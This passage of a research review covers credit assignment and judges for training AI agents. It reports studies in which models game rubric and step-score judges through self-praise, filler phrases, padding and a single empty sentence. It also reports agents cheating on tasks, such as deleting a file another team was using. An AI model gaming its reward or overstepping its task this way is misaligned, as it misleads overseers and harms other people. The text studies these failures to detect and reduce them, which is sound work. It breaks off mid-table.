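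DM-PRM shows how a rule can fail to carry over. In ALFWorld, it calculates the credit for a step as

c = (p − mean) / standard deviation

where p is the probability that the step made progress, and the mean and standard deviation cover all the steps in the group of attempts. (The formula treats any standard deviation below 0.1 as 0.1.) In WebShop, Fan and colleagues found that this formula would train the agent to browse more and buy less. An untrained agent often picks the wrong options and buys the wrong product, so those actions get low scores on average, while searching and going back get high ones. The formula then favors browsing, even though an agent can't succeed without buying something.

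Suppose the mean score for all steps is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.2, with searches averaging 0.7 and purchases 0.2. A better-than-usual purchase that scores 0.4 gets a credit of −0.5, while an average search gets +1. For WebShop, Fan and colleagues changed the formula to compare each step only with others of the same kind. The purchase then gets (0.4 − 0.2) / 0.2 = +1, and the average search gets zero. They also reduced the weight of the credit from 1 to 0.3. With these changes, DM-PRM raised GRPO's success rate in WebShop from 59.1% to 72.2%.

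The failure came from what the formula compared the untrained agent's purchases with. It didn't depend on any single wrong verdict, as many of those purchases were bad, and the judge was the same model in both environments. An agent trained in ALFWorld could do well in unfamiliar rooms without revealing this problem, because the formula was never applied to shopping.

Fan and colleagues could spot the problem before training by checking the average score for each kind of action in the first batch of attempts. If the actions needed to finish a task score below average, the ALFWorld formula is unsafe. The check takes little work, but it requires knowing which actions those are.

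Dr.Credit may have a similar weakness outside research, because it also compares every tool turn with the average for the whole group. If a customer-service agent correctly issued a refund, it would find no new evidence on that turn. The turn would earn zero credit, and its step-level advantage would be negative whenever other turns in the group had earned credit. Only the advantage from the final outcome could offset this. TRCA is less exposed because it compares steps taken in similar situations.

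## Whether step judges and failure attributors stay accurate in new environments

Retraining an agent in a new environment with the same credit rule can work well only if the judge still distinguishes good steps from bad ones there. Gandhi and colleagues audited DRACO's verdicts only on AppWorld, so their audit can't show how accurate DRACO's judges would be elsewhere. Most of the direct evidence comes from two kinds of related system. Step scorers, also called process reward models, rate single actions without a rubric, and attributors identify the step that caused a failure.

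### Step scorers on unfamiliar tools

*ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models as step scorers for tool-using agents. The benchmark has 984 pairs of actions taken from four older benchmarks (BFCL, ToolSandbox, GTA and ToolTalk). For each pair, the scorer reads the task history and tool descriptions, then chooses between a correct next action and a plausible but incorrect one, so guessing would score 50%.

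Four scorers built for mathematics or web navigation averaged between 49.2% and 52.8%, close to chance, but some scored far from chance on individual benchmarks. Qwen2.5-Math-7B chose the correct action in 29.7% of the GTA pairs and 69.4% of the ToolTalk pairs, while Math-Shepherd scored 59.3% and 33.6%. With 118 test pairs in GTA and 86 in ToolTalk, scores near 30% are too low to be luck. These scorers systematically rate the wrong action higher in some environments, so a credit rule that relied on them there would reinforce mistakes.

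It is less clear whether moving to new tasks reduced the scorers' accuracy. General-purpose models of about the same size did no better: Qwen3-8B scored 53.7% and LLaMA-3-8B scored 44.8%. Training on mathematics or web navigation didn't produce a useful scorer for other tools, but a small model might have struggled with these pairs anyway.

Large commercial models averaged 73% to 75% but scored only 41% to 46% on BFCL. One BFCL example suggests that relying on general knowledge may mislead them. A user asks the agent to copy some files into a folder, but the copy tool accepts only names in the current directory, so the agent has to change directory first. A judge that relies on general knowledge could easily prefer the incorrect action, which copies the files directly, because that would work on most computers.

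Wrong labels may also explain part of the low accuracy on BFCL. Li and colleagues used three models to verify the labels, including GPT-5 and Claude-4.5-haiku. When tested as scorers, both of these models rejected the labeled answer in more than half of the BFCL pairs. People agreed with 96 of 100 verified labels, but that sample came from the whole benchmark, not just BFCL.

### Scorers trained on some tools and tested on others

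Li and colleagues also trained three scorers from a small model, Qwen3-4B. They trained on 542 pairs from BFCL and ToolSandbox and held out GTA and ToolTalk. The first scorer learned to give the correct answer, and the second learned to imitate a larger model's reasoning before answering. The third had a further stage of reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for choosing the correct action and 0 otherwise.

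The table shows each version's average accuracy on new pairs from the two familiar benchmarks and on the two held-out ones.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | BFCL and ToolSandbox | GTA and ToolTalk | Relative change on GTA and ToolTalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 34.0 | 64.9 | |
| Supervised, answers only | 62.7 | 51.6 | −20.4% |
| Supervised, with reasoning | 70.4 | 56.0 | −13.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.2 | 79.0 | +21.8% |

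Li and colleagues do not state the baseline for the percentages in the last column, but all three match a comparison with the untrained model on the held-out benchmarks, not with each scorer's own accuracy on familiar tools. In percentage points, the changes are −13.3, −8.9 and +14.2.

Supervised training therefore made the scorer much better on familiar tools but worse than an untrained model on unfamiliar ones. A developer who tested it only on BFCL and ToolSandbox would have seen a large improvement. Nearly all of the answers-only version's loss came from GTA, where it fell from 63.5% to 38.1%. It fell by only about a point on ToolTalk.

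The reinforcement-learning result is the most encouraging in the study, but it is unclear how much of the gain came from the type of training, because this version started from a supervised model and then trained for longer. The task is also easier than judging steps for credit assignment, because the scorer only has to compare a correct action with an incorrect one, while DRACO's judge has to decide whether a step was good without seeing a better one.

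A developer with correct trajectories from the new environment could generate training data by inserting mistakes into them. Li and colleagues tried this on GTA and ToolTalk. On GTA, the answers-only and reinforcement-learning scorers both improved by more than 22% in relative terms. A 22% gain would raise the answers-only scorer from 38.1% to about 46.5%, still well below the untrained model. On ToolTalk, the answers-only scorer got slightly worse and the reinforcement-learning scorer barely improved.

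These accuracy differences affect agents' performance. When Li and colleagues used the scorers to guide a search over eight candidates, the more accurate scorers produced larger gains on both GTA and BFCL. Scorers below 50% accuracy often made results worse than using no scorer.

### Attributors on unfamiliar failures

Attribution is harder because the attributor must pick one step out of a whole trajectory. In *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to make this easier with DuoTrace, a filter that shortens the trajectory before a language model reads it.

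DuoTrace trains a small neural network to compress and then reconstruct the steps of successful trajectories. In a failed trajectory, steps that the network reconstructs badly are unusual and therefore suspicious. A step ranks higher still if it is more unusual than its parent, the step that invoked it:

R = Z + α × max(0, Z − Z_parent)

where Z is the step's reconstruction error relative to the rest of the trajectory and α sets the weight of the comparison. DuoTrace keeps the top 20% of steps, along with their parents and the steps they invoked. A language model then looks for the decisive error among them.

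The table shows how often four attributors named the right step, first without DuoTrace and then with it. GPT-5 and Qwen3.5-plus used a simple prompt. ECHO and CORRECT are more elaborate procedures that ran on Qwen3.5-plus. DuoTrace was not trained on the log formats of AgentErrorBench or LongRCA's RealWorld set.

| Attributor | Who&When | AgentErrorBench | LongRCA RealWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 16.3 → 29.9 | 14.6 → 23.3 | 5.2 → 14.6 |
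| Qwen3.5-plus | 31.5 → 39.7 | 15.5 → 24.2 | 7.3 → 16.7 |
| ECHO | 35.9 → 41.3 | 18.4 → 27.7 | 4.2 → 17.7 |
| CORRECT | 41.9 → 50.0 | 21.4 → 30.1 | 9.4 → 22.9 |

The filter's benefit carried over well, with gains of about 9 points on AgentErrorBench and 9 to 14 on RealWorld. But even the best combination missed the right step in 70% of AgentErrorBench failures and 77% of RealWorld ones. GPT-5's low scores mainly show that these benchmarks are hard. They don't show a loss from distribution shift, because GPT-5 was never trained for Who&When.

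A smaller test held out task types instead of log formats. DuoTrace trained on information retrieval, programming and text processing tasks, then filtered 46 failures in mathematics, data analysis and tasks involving images or other media. With the filter, each of the four attributors found about three more errors. The gain is consistent but rests on very few cases.

### One attributor, four test sets

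In *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an attributor and tested it on four sets of failures not used in its development. Their method, CoEvo-RSI, alternates between improving a 9-billion-parameter model and improving its harness (the prompts, tools and control program around it). The table compares CoEvo-RSI with GSPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that changes only the model, and Meta-Harness, which changes only the harness. Scores are the percentage of failures in which the attributor named the right step.

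| Attributor | Who&When, hand-built system | Who&When, generated systems | Who&When Pro | TraceElephant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 15.5 | 31.8 | 49.7 | 4.1 |
| CoEvo-RSI | 29.3 | 44.7 | 57.4 | 28.9 |
| GSPO | 20.7 | 42.9 | 63.4 | 38.4 |
| Meta-Harness | 15.5 | 45.2 | 55.3 | 9.1 |
| Qwen3.8-Max, prompted | 12.1 | 11.1 | 72.4 | 32.4 |

CoEvo-RSI beat its starting model on all four sets, so what it learned transfers to other collections of failures. However, the ranking of methods changed between sets. CoEvo-RSI beat GSPO on both parts of Who&When but trailed it by 6 points on Who&When Pro and 9.5 on TraceElephant. Meta-Harness was slightly ahead of CoEvo-RSI on the generated systems and almost 20 points behind it on TraceElephant.

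Qwen3.8-Max found 72.4% of the errors in Who&When Pro, where researchers planted the errors, but only 11.1% and 12.1% in the two parts of Who&When, where the agents made their own. A developer who chose the attributor with the best Who&When Pro score would therefore have picked the worst one in the table for Who&When. Su and colleagues limit their claim to failures of the same general kind and say that good results on those don't imply transfer to unrelated domains.

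### Attribution without step labels

If labels from one environment don't transfer reliably to another, an attributor that doesn't train on them could be easier to use in a new environment. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* introduces SOAP, which needs only a reference set of trajectories known to have failed.

SOAP has a language model read each step and records the model's internal state as a vector. It then finds the main directions in which the vectors in the reference set vary. Most steps are ordinary, even in failed attempts, so these directions mainly describe ordinary behavior. A step's error score is about 1/q, where q is the average squared size of its vector along selected directions. Steps that fit the ordinary pattern poorly therefore score high.

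A wrong click can lead to a series of failed retries that look worse than the click itself. SOAP therefore passes some of the suspicion back:

final score of step i = S_i + γ × B_i

where S_i is the step's own score and B_i is a weighted average of the scores of later steps. The weights depend on how much attention the model paid to step i when it read those later steps, and γ controls how much suspicion goes back.

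With Qwen3.5-9B, SOAP found 47.6% of the errors in Who&When's generated systems and 34.5% in its hand-built one. CORRECT with DuoTrace did better on the generated systems (58.7%) but worse on the hand-built one (31.0%). The comparison is loose because SOAP's test used only half of each set.

Swapping reference sets among the two parts of Who&When and two parts of TraceElephant always lowered SOAP's accuracy, but often only moderately. With DeepSeek-8B as the model, accuracy on the generated systems was 45.5% with their own reference set and 39.7% with one from the hand-built system. On one part of TraceElephant, the same swap lowered accuracy from 42.6% to 35.7%. A reference set from outside these benchmarks didn't always lower accuracy. On the hand-built system, the same model reached 32.2% with failed runs from MCP-Atlas, a collection of tool-use tasks, and 28.7% with the system's own reference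 set, but the difference is only about one failure in a test set of 29.

These tests probably understate the loss in a truly new environment, because SOAP still used labeled failures from the target benchmark to choose its settings. Those settings matter a lot. When random directions replaced the ones from the reference set, SOAP with Qwen3.5-9B still found 33.3% of the errors in the generated systems, compared with 12.1% for choosing a step at random. Much of SOAP's accuracy therefore doesn't depend on the reference set, which is the only part these transfer tests changed.

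The best settings also differ between benchmarks. On Who&When, SOAP did best when it passed suspicion from each step back to only one or two earlier steps. On one part of TraceElephant, SOAP found 15.9% of errors with that setting and 21.0% without passing any suspicion back. A developer with no labeled failures from the new environment couldn't tell that the setting was making SOAP less accurate.

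### Why accuracy falls

Attributors can learn where errors usually occur. Feng, Sui and colleagues (2026) found in *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* that the human-labeled errors in Who&When tend to come early. When they planted errors themselves, they followed earlier work and chose the step uniformly at random. If natural errors cluster near the start, an attributor trained on evenly spread errors will look in the wrong places.

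Some attributors have a preference for early steps built in. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *StepFinder*, add a position term to the error score of each step:

b_t = −(t − 1) / (T − 1)

where t is the step's position and T the number of steps. The first step gets 0 and the last gets −1. They multiply this term by 0.4 for Who&When's generated systems and by 0.75 for its hand-built one. It helps on both, since removing it lowered accuracy by 2.7 and 2.9 points.

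Zhu and colleagues intend the position term mainly to settle cases where several steps look equally suspicious. But if a company's refund agents usually handle the order correctly and go wrong only in the final message, the term would count against the right answer. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* tested StepFinder on one part of TraceElephant, where it found only 6.7% of the errors, compared with 5.2% for random choice. That version also used a different model to read the steps, so the position term may not explain the poor result.

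Longer trajectories make attribution harder too, partly because there are more steps to choose from. Trajectories from Who&When's generated systems have at most 10 turns, while those from the hand-built system average 52 and reach 130. ErrorProbe, which has GPT-5 diagnose a failure and then check its diagnosis, found 49.2% of the errors in the shorter trajectories and 16.1% in the longer ones. The accuracy of random choice drops by a similar proportion, from 12.1% to 5.1%, so the lower score doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-5 reasons less well about long trajectories.

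In a long trajectory, the error can also fall outside the text a scoring model reads. SOAP's model reads at most 8,192 tokens at a time and drops the oldest steps when they don't fit. In the software-engineering set-up from Zhang's survey, where trajectories averaged 131,000 tokens, it would read only about a sixteenth of an average trajectory at once. It would still score every step, but it couldn't directly link a late symptom to an error in a step it had dropped.

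New tools change what counts as a mistake, as in the file-copying example, and new log formats change the information available to the attributor. Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of missing information by hiding 20% of the text fields in Who&When logs. Accuracy fell by an average of 8.6 points without DuoTrace and 4.7 points with it. They left the links between steps intact, so the test doesn't cover logs that omit which step invoked which.

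DuoTrace has its own weakness in new environments because it looks for steps that differ from the successful ones it learned from. It may flag a correct call to an unfamiliar tool and miss a wrong action that resembles a successful step. If the filter drops the decisive error, the language model may never receive it.

Criteria and reference sets also go out of date. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* warns that a collection of successful trajectories can become stale as agents and tasks change. DRACO's fixed rubric also became stale when the agent learned to pass nearly all of it. Writing new criteria for each task, as DRACO does, keeps them relevant but can't supply facts the judge lacks. A judge without information about the copy tool's restriction could write a sensible criterion, such as "copied the files to the right folder", and still pass the wrong action.

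### Returning a set of steps

An attributor that is often wrong could return several candidate steps instead of one. Feng and colleagues use conformal prediction, a statistical method, to make this set of candidates large enough to contain the decisive error with a chosen probability, such as 80%.

The method needs a scorer that estimates how likely each step is to be the error, and a calibration set of failures whose decisive errors people have already labeled. One version, right filtering, suits environments where errors tend to come early. For each calibration failure, it adds up the scorer's estimates from the first step to the known error and divides by the length of the trajectory:

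s = (p_1 + p_2 + … + p_j) / T

where p_t is the estimate for step t, j is the position of the error and T is the number of steps. With n calibration failures and a target of 80%, the threshold is the kth smallest value of s, where k is 0.8 × (n + 1) rounded up. For a new failure, the method starts at the first step and keeps adding steps as long as the same sum, divided by the length, stays at or below the threshold.

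Suppose a developer has nine labeled failures, so k is 8, and the eighth-smallest value is 0.25. A new failure has five steps with estimates of 0.2, 0.6, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1. The running totals divided by five are 0.04, 0.16, 0.22, 0.30 and 0.32. The method returns the first three steps because their values are below 0.25.

The guarantee comes from ranking the values of s. The new failure has its own value, which the developer can't calculate without knowing where the error is. If the new failure comes from the same source as the other nine, its value is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 10. It has an 8 in 10 chance of being among the eight smallest, and if it is, the returned set contains the error. The guarantee holds even if the scorer is bad, though a bad scorer usually produces larger sets.

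It does require the calibration failures and the new failure to be exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent samples from the same environment meet this condition, but failures from a new agent or a new set of tools may not, because their values of s could tend to be higher or lower.

In an extreme case, coverage can fall to half its target. If a scorer gives every step the same estimate, s depends only on how far into the trajectory the error comes. Suppose 80% of the calibration errors fall in the first 40% of their trajectories. If the developer asks for 80% coverage, the method will return roughly the first 40% of every new trajectory. In an environment where errors are spread evenly, that set contains the error only 40% of the time.

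Real scorers are somewhat more informative than that, but the experiments suggest that much of the result still depends on the position of steps. On mathematics problems attempted by a group of agents called DyLAN, where most errors came early, right filtering removed 64% of the average trajectory using GPT-4o-mini's estimates and 65% using a specially trained scorer's. Yet in a separate test on mathematics problems, the trained scorer picked the right step 73.1% of the time, while GPT-4o-mini did so 11.0% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Since the better scorer hardly improved the sets, they must have depended mainly on where errors usually fell.

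Feng and colleagues confirmed that coverage matched the target over 1,000 random splits of the same data. Random splitting makes the calibration and test failures exchangeable, as the method requires, so the experiment doesn't test the method in a new environment. They acknowledge this requirement as a limitation and point to other conformal methods that can adjust to distribution shift.

The sets are also large. On Who&When, the best version that returned consecutive steps removed only 31% of the average trajectory at 80% coverage. For a trajectory of 52 steps, that would leave about 36 to check. This could save a person some reading, but it would help a credit rule very little, since spreading the blame evenly over 36 of 52 steps is not very different from giving every step the same advantage.

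A developer can restore the guarantee by recalibrating on labeled failures from the new environment, without retraining the scorer. With 49 such failures and a target of 80%, the expected coverage is between 80% and 82%. This coverage is averaged over all failures, so it could still be much lower for the longest ones.

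## What happens when training rewards whatever the judge accepts

A judge that is accurate on ordinary trajectories can become much less accurate during training, even if the judge never changes, because training makes the behavior that the judge wrongly accepts more common.

### How a judging error becomes a habit

Suppose the refund agent never checks for a confirmation and ends each attempt with a message that sounds either certain or hesitant. As in the earlier example, the judge wrongly passes 60% of the certain messages and 10% of the hesitant ones. If x is the share of messages that sound certain, the average push toward certainty in the simplest kind of reinforcement learning is

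push = x × (1 − x) × (0.6 − 0.1)

When 2% of the messages sound certain, the push is about 0.01. At 50% it is 0.125, about 13 times stronger. The push is weak when the style is rare because training has few examples to reinforce, and it weakens again when nearly every message uses the style because there are few alternatives to compare it with. The style therefore spreads slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which changes the size of the push but not its direction.

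The formula depends only on how often the agent writes each message and how often the judge passes it. It therefore applies even if the agent has no information that a judge exists or that its message is unfounded.

If the agent sometimes checked for a confirmation and the judge nearly always passed those attempts, training would favor checking over both styles of message. But if the agent rarely checked at the start, messages that sound certain could become common before checking did.

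### Which weaknesses training finds first

Real judges have several weaknesses at once, so it is hard to tell when a model starts to exploit one of them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted weaknesses of their own. Their test environment, CHERRL, calculates the training reward as

reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 × bonus

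Wang and colleagues used GRPO to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, to write single answers, with Qwen3.5-27B as both judges. One set of tasks tested instruction following and the other health advice. The bonus was 1 if the second judge detected a chosen feature in the answer and 0 otherwise. The four features were particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a specific layout.

Wang and colleagues considered hacking to have started once two measures had each passed a threshold: the gap between the boosted and ordinary scores, and the share of high-scoring answers that contained the feature. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the starting point that came up most often.

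| Task | Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio early in training | Training step when hacking began | Benchmark score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Layout | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
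| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |

The model scored 47.4 on the health benchmark and 33.3 on the instruction benchmark when trained without a bonus, and every hacked model scored lower.

The odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in good and poor answers during the first 60 training steps. A ratio above 1 means that it was more common in good answers. On both tasks, hacking began earlier when the ratio was higher. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on good work also spreads the features that often accompany it. Six runs are too few to establish this firmly, but the order stayed the same when the researchers changed the bonus size. If the pattern also holds for agents, the refund agent would quickly learn that a judge favors confident closing messages, since successful attempts usually end with one.

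Self-praise took longest to appear but did the most damage, so a short trial run could miss the worst weakness.

Once hacking began, most features became at least 40% more frequent within 100 training steps. The layout spread more slowly, probably because it was hard for Qwen3-4B to produce. When asked for each feature directly, the model produced the layout 66% of the time and the others 95% to 100% of the time. A more capable model might exploit such a weakness sooner.

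The model never started hacking in two other runs, one that rewarded blessing phrases in the instruction tasks and the other the layout in the health tasks. Wang and colleagues suspect that the features were too rare there for the model to find in time.

Scoring with another judge won't necessarily reveal the problem. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark scored by a language model, the self-praising model from the instruction tasks scored 10.5, while the model trained without a bonus scored 8.5.

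### How often current agents cheat

Training can reinforce a shortcut only if the agent sometimes takes it. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often 20 models cheat on ordinary agent tasks. The share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios, was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

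Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. Faisal describes an agent that was asked to free up space in a shared cache and deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using.

Training can reinforce cheating even when it is rare. If training tasks tempted agents as often as these scenarios do, about 6% of eight-attempt groups would include at least one cheating attempt at a cheating rate of 0.8%, and about 49% would at a rate of 8.0%. If the judge passed only the cheating attempt in a group, GRPO would reinforce it strongly.

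The tracker tests finished models, whose developers used many kinds of training, so it can't show whether rubric rewards made any of them more likely to cheat.

### Wrong verdicts and missing criteria

A model's rubric score can rise without a matching gain in quality if the judge credits criteria that the answer doesn't meet or the rubric omits something important. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measures these two problems separately.

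In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained to answer medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Three reference judges, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then scored the same answers against the same rubrics. Before this training, false passes made up 10.3% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on medical answers and 19.8% on science answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 4.8% and 5.5%.

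Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria the training judge had newly credited. The table shows the share that all three reference judges rejected, weighted by each criterion's importance.

| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, with no upward trend | 19% to 28%, with no upward trend |

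The rising share of false credits may reflect slower genuine improvement rather than more frequent false credits. If 60 real gains and 40 false ones became 20 real and 40 false, the false share would rise from 40% to 67%. But the medical model trained with the weak judge also declined on HealthBench, an outside test with rubrics written by physicians. Its score peaked at training step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge improved until the end of training.

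Both judges made similar kinds of mistakes, but the weak judge made about seven times as many. In 36% of the 53,447 false credits, the answer met only part of a criterion that had several requirements. In another 35%, the judge credited something the answer had only implied or left out, and in the rest it accepted a loose match. A judge could make the first kind of mistake on the refund criterion "applied every refund rule that covers it" by passing it after seeing the agent apply just one rule.

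Mahmoud and colleagues looked for gaps in the rubrics by having the reference judges compare answers from before and after training, with and without the rubric. For the medical model trained with the strong judge, the judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers were 1.07 points more complete but 0.85 points less accurate and 2.91 points less concise.

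The rubrics' weighting may explain this. Criteria that asked for something to be present, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that asked for correctness or for something to be left out carried only 8.6%. A model could therefore gain credit by adding relevant claims and lose little when some of them were false. This evidence is only correlational, since Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train on a more balanced rubric.

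Using the stronger judge reduced the loss of overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. But it did not remove the problem, because even a perfect judge can't deduct credit for a fault that no criterion mentions. In science, where the loss was smallest, the trained model still won only 37.6% of the comparisons made without a rubric.

These comparisons rely on language-model judges, which may have their own biases. However, such judges often favor longer answers, and that bias would have helped the trained model.

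### High step scores for wrong mathematics

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested models that score individual steps of mathematical reasoning from 0 to 1. Each step is part of a written solution and involves no tool call or reply from an environment.

They first edited existing solutions and measured how the scores changed. Rewording, reordering, lengthening or shortening the text changed the average score by at most 0.04. Adding an unfounded assumption lowered the average score by 0.78 with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, but by only 0.15 with Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B. Changing the numbers in the question so that they no longer matched the solution lowered it by 0.85 with Qwen's scorer and 0.45 with Skywork's. Style rightly had little effect on Skywork's scores, but so did some serious errors.

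Tiwari and colleagues then used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition. With Skywork's 1.5B scorer, each attempt's reward was the score of its last step. The reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%. With Qwen's 7B scorer, each attempt's reward was its lowest step score. The reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps, while accuracy fell to zero.

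This result shows that the reward can approach its maximum even when almost no answers are correct. The problems were probably too hard for such a small model, which left few correct solutions for training to reinforce, so step scores might not fail as badly on easier problems.

The model trained on Qwen's scores learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no mathematics, so the scorer found no error in it. A reward that only penalizes mistakes can favor doing nothing. TRCA avoids this problem by also rewarding progress, and DRACO's judge can fail an attempt for leaving out a required action.

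With Skywork's scorer, the model learned to write elaborate but flawed solutions. Training raised the average reward on new problems from 0.246 to 0.641. Rewording the solutions without changing their mathematics lowered it to 0.472, so wording accounted for about 43% of the gain. The rest of the gain may not reflect better mathematics, because a scorer can also overrate flawed content.

Rewording had little effect in the first test, which suggested that Skywork's scorer was hard to influence through style, although that test used the larger 7B version. Ordinary solutions may not contain the phrasing that a model learns when it trains on the scores, so a developer would need to repeat such tests on solutions written after training.

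### Changing which criteria count

If a rubric stays the same, training can keep reinforcing any trick that satisfies one of its criteria. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by ignoring a random selection of criteria at each training step. All attempts at the same question are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores are still comparable.

GPT-4o-mini judged the Qwen3 models during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 served as the reference judge on outside benchmarks. Without dropout, the 8B model's reference score on medical questions peaked at 31.2% around training step 240 and then fell, while its score from the training judge rose to 72%. The gap between the judges grew from 29 to 44 points. On science questions, the reference score fell by about 22 points from its peak. By then, every science answer hit the length limit, and much of the text was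 repeated headings and placeholder lists.

The table shows averages for the 8B model over training steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria dropped | Medical, reference score | Medical, gap between judges | Science, reference score | Science, gap between judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 40.3 | 50.4 | 37.2 |
| About 30% | 29.2 | 38.7 | 56.8 | 29.9 |
| About 50% | 30.1 | 38.4 | 57.4 | 29.5 |

Dropout clearly helped in science but made only a small difference in medicine, and most of the gap between the judges remained in both. Even with half the criteria dropped, the science score fell 16 points from its peak.

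Yang, Guo and colleagues offer a tentative explanation. Suppose two answers each beat their group's average by 1 point, one through a single criterion and the other through ten criteria worth 0.1 each. If every criterion has a 50% chance of counting, both leads average 0.5, but the first lead has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the second about 0.16. The answer that depends on one criterion therefore provides a less reliable training signal.

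Dropout is less effective when several criteria require nearly the same thing. If three such criteria are each dropped independently at a 50% rate, all three are absent only 12.5% of the time. Yang, Guo and colleagues therefore grouped similar criteria and dropped each group as a unit, which improved the reference score further on both subjects and at every model size.

The method needs no extra judge calls, but dropping too many criteria leaves important requirements uncovered. On medical questions, the 8B model's average reference score matched or exceeded the baseline when 20% to 50% of the criteria were dropped, but was 0.5 points below it when 60% were dropped.

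This drawback could be worse for step credit. The median DRACO step depends on a single criterion, so dropping half the criteria would leave many steps with no verdict of their own.

Stopping training early might work almost as well as dropping criteria. In medicine, the best reference score at any point in training was 31.5% with half the criteria dropped and 31.2% with none dropped. But a developer would need to know when to stop, and regular checks by a reference judge are expensive.

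Mahmoud and colleagues found a possible signal for when to stop training that needs no judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely the same answers became without it. The difference shrinks as the model learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. In all four runs, the signal gave a stopping point within 100 training steps of the best reference score.

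### Repairing the rubric before training

Dropout can't add a missing criterion. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to find omissions and vague criteria before training begins. Its method, RubricArmor, has one language model write a bad answer that passes every criterion. If a separate judge confirms that the answer has a serious defect, another model revises the rubric to catch it. This repeats for up to seven rounds.

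In one example, the original rubric checks only whether the answer names Paris as the capital of France. An answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full credit, so the revised rubric also checks where the answer places Paris.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of answers for which the better one was known. Averaged over nine test sets, rubrics written directly by a language model favored the better answer 70.11% of the time, compared with 77.09% for RubricArmor. RubricArmor's accuracy fell to 71.69% when the model only described possible defects instead of writing an actual bad answer.

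They also trained three models on 2,000 questions with each type of rubric. RubricArmor had the best result in 13 of 15 combinations of model and metric. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for answer length. ChasingTail is another method for refining rubrics.

| Model | Before training | Rubrics written directly | ChasingTail | RubricArmor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 15.6 | 18.2 | 22.8 | 24.3 |
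| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 28.9 | 30.2 | 31.9 | 33.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 40.0 | 41.7 | 41.9 | 42.4 |

The advantage over directly written rubrics was less than a point for Qwen3-4B, the strongest of the three models. The results are also only indirect evidence of less reward hacking, because Yang, Zhang and colleagues did not track the gap between a training judge and a reference judge.

Unlike dropout, RubricArmor doesn't reduce a rubric's coverage. On one benchmark, the average rubric grew only from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria, so the repairs mostly changed existing criteria. Its coverage is limited by the bad answers the attacking model can generate, and if the judge that confirms defects makes a mistake, RubricArmor can add a bad criterion. It also needs several rounds of model calls for each rubric.

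For agents, the attack would have to be a whole trajectory, including realistic replies from the environment. This would be practical for TRCA, which writes its tests once per benchmark. DRACO would have to repeat the process throughout training because it writes new criteria for every group of attempts.

### Dividing a weak judge's reward

In a Stanford course project, *Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored “Private” Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor*, Park looked at whether the rule for dividing credit affects reward hacking. Park trained teams of three Llama-3.1-8B agents to write code together. A smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, read their conversation and code and gave the reward without seeing the unit tests.

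Park compared three ways of dividing this reward. The agents could share the same score, or the monitor could grade each agent directly. With counterfactual credit, each agent received

credit = monitor's score − monitor's score after replacing that agent's contribution

where the replacement was another sample from the same agent. The table shows results on 50 new tasks, averaged over five training runs.

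| Credit rule | Monitor's score | True pass rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared score | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Direct grade for each agent | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
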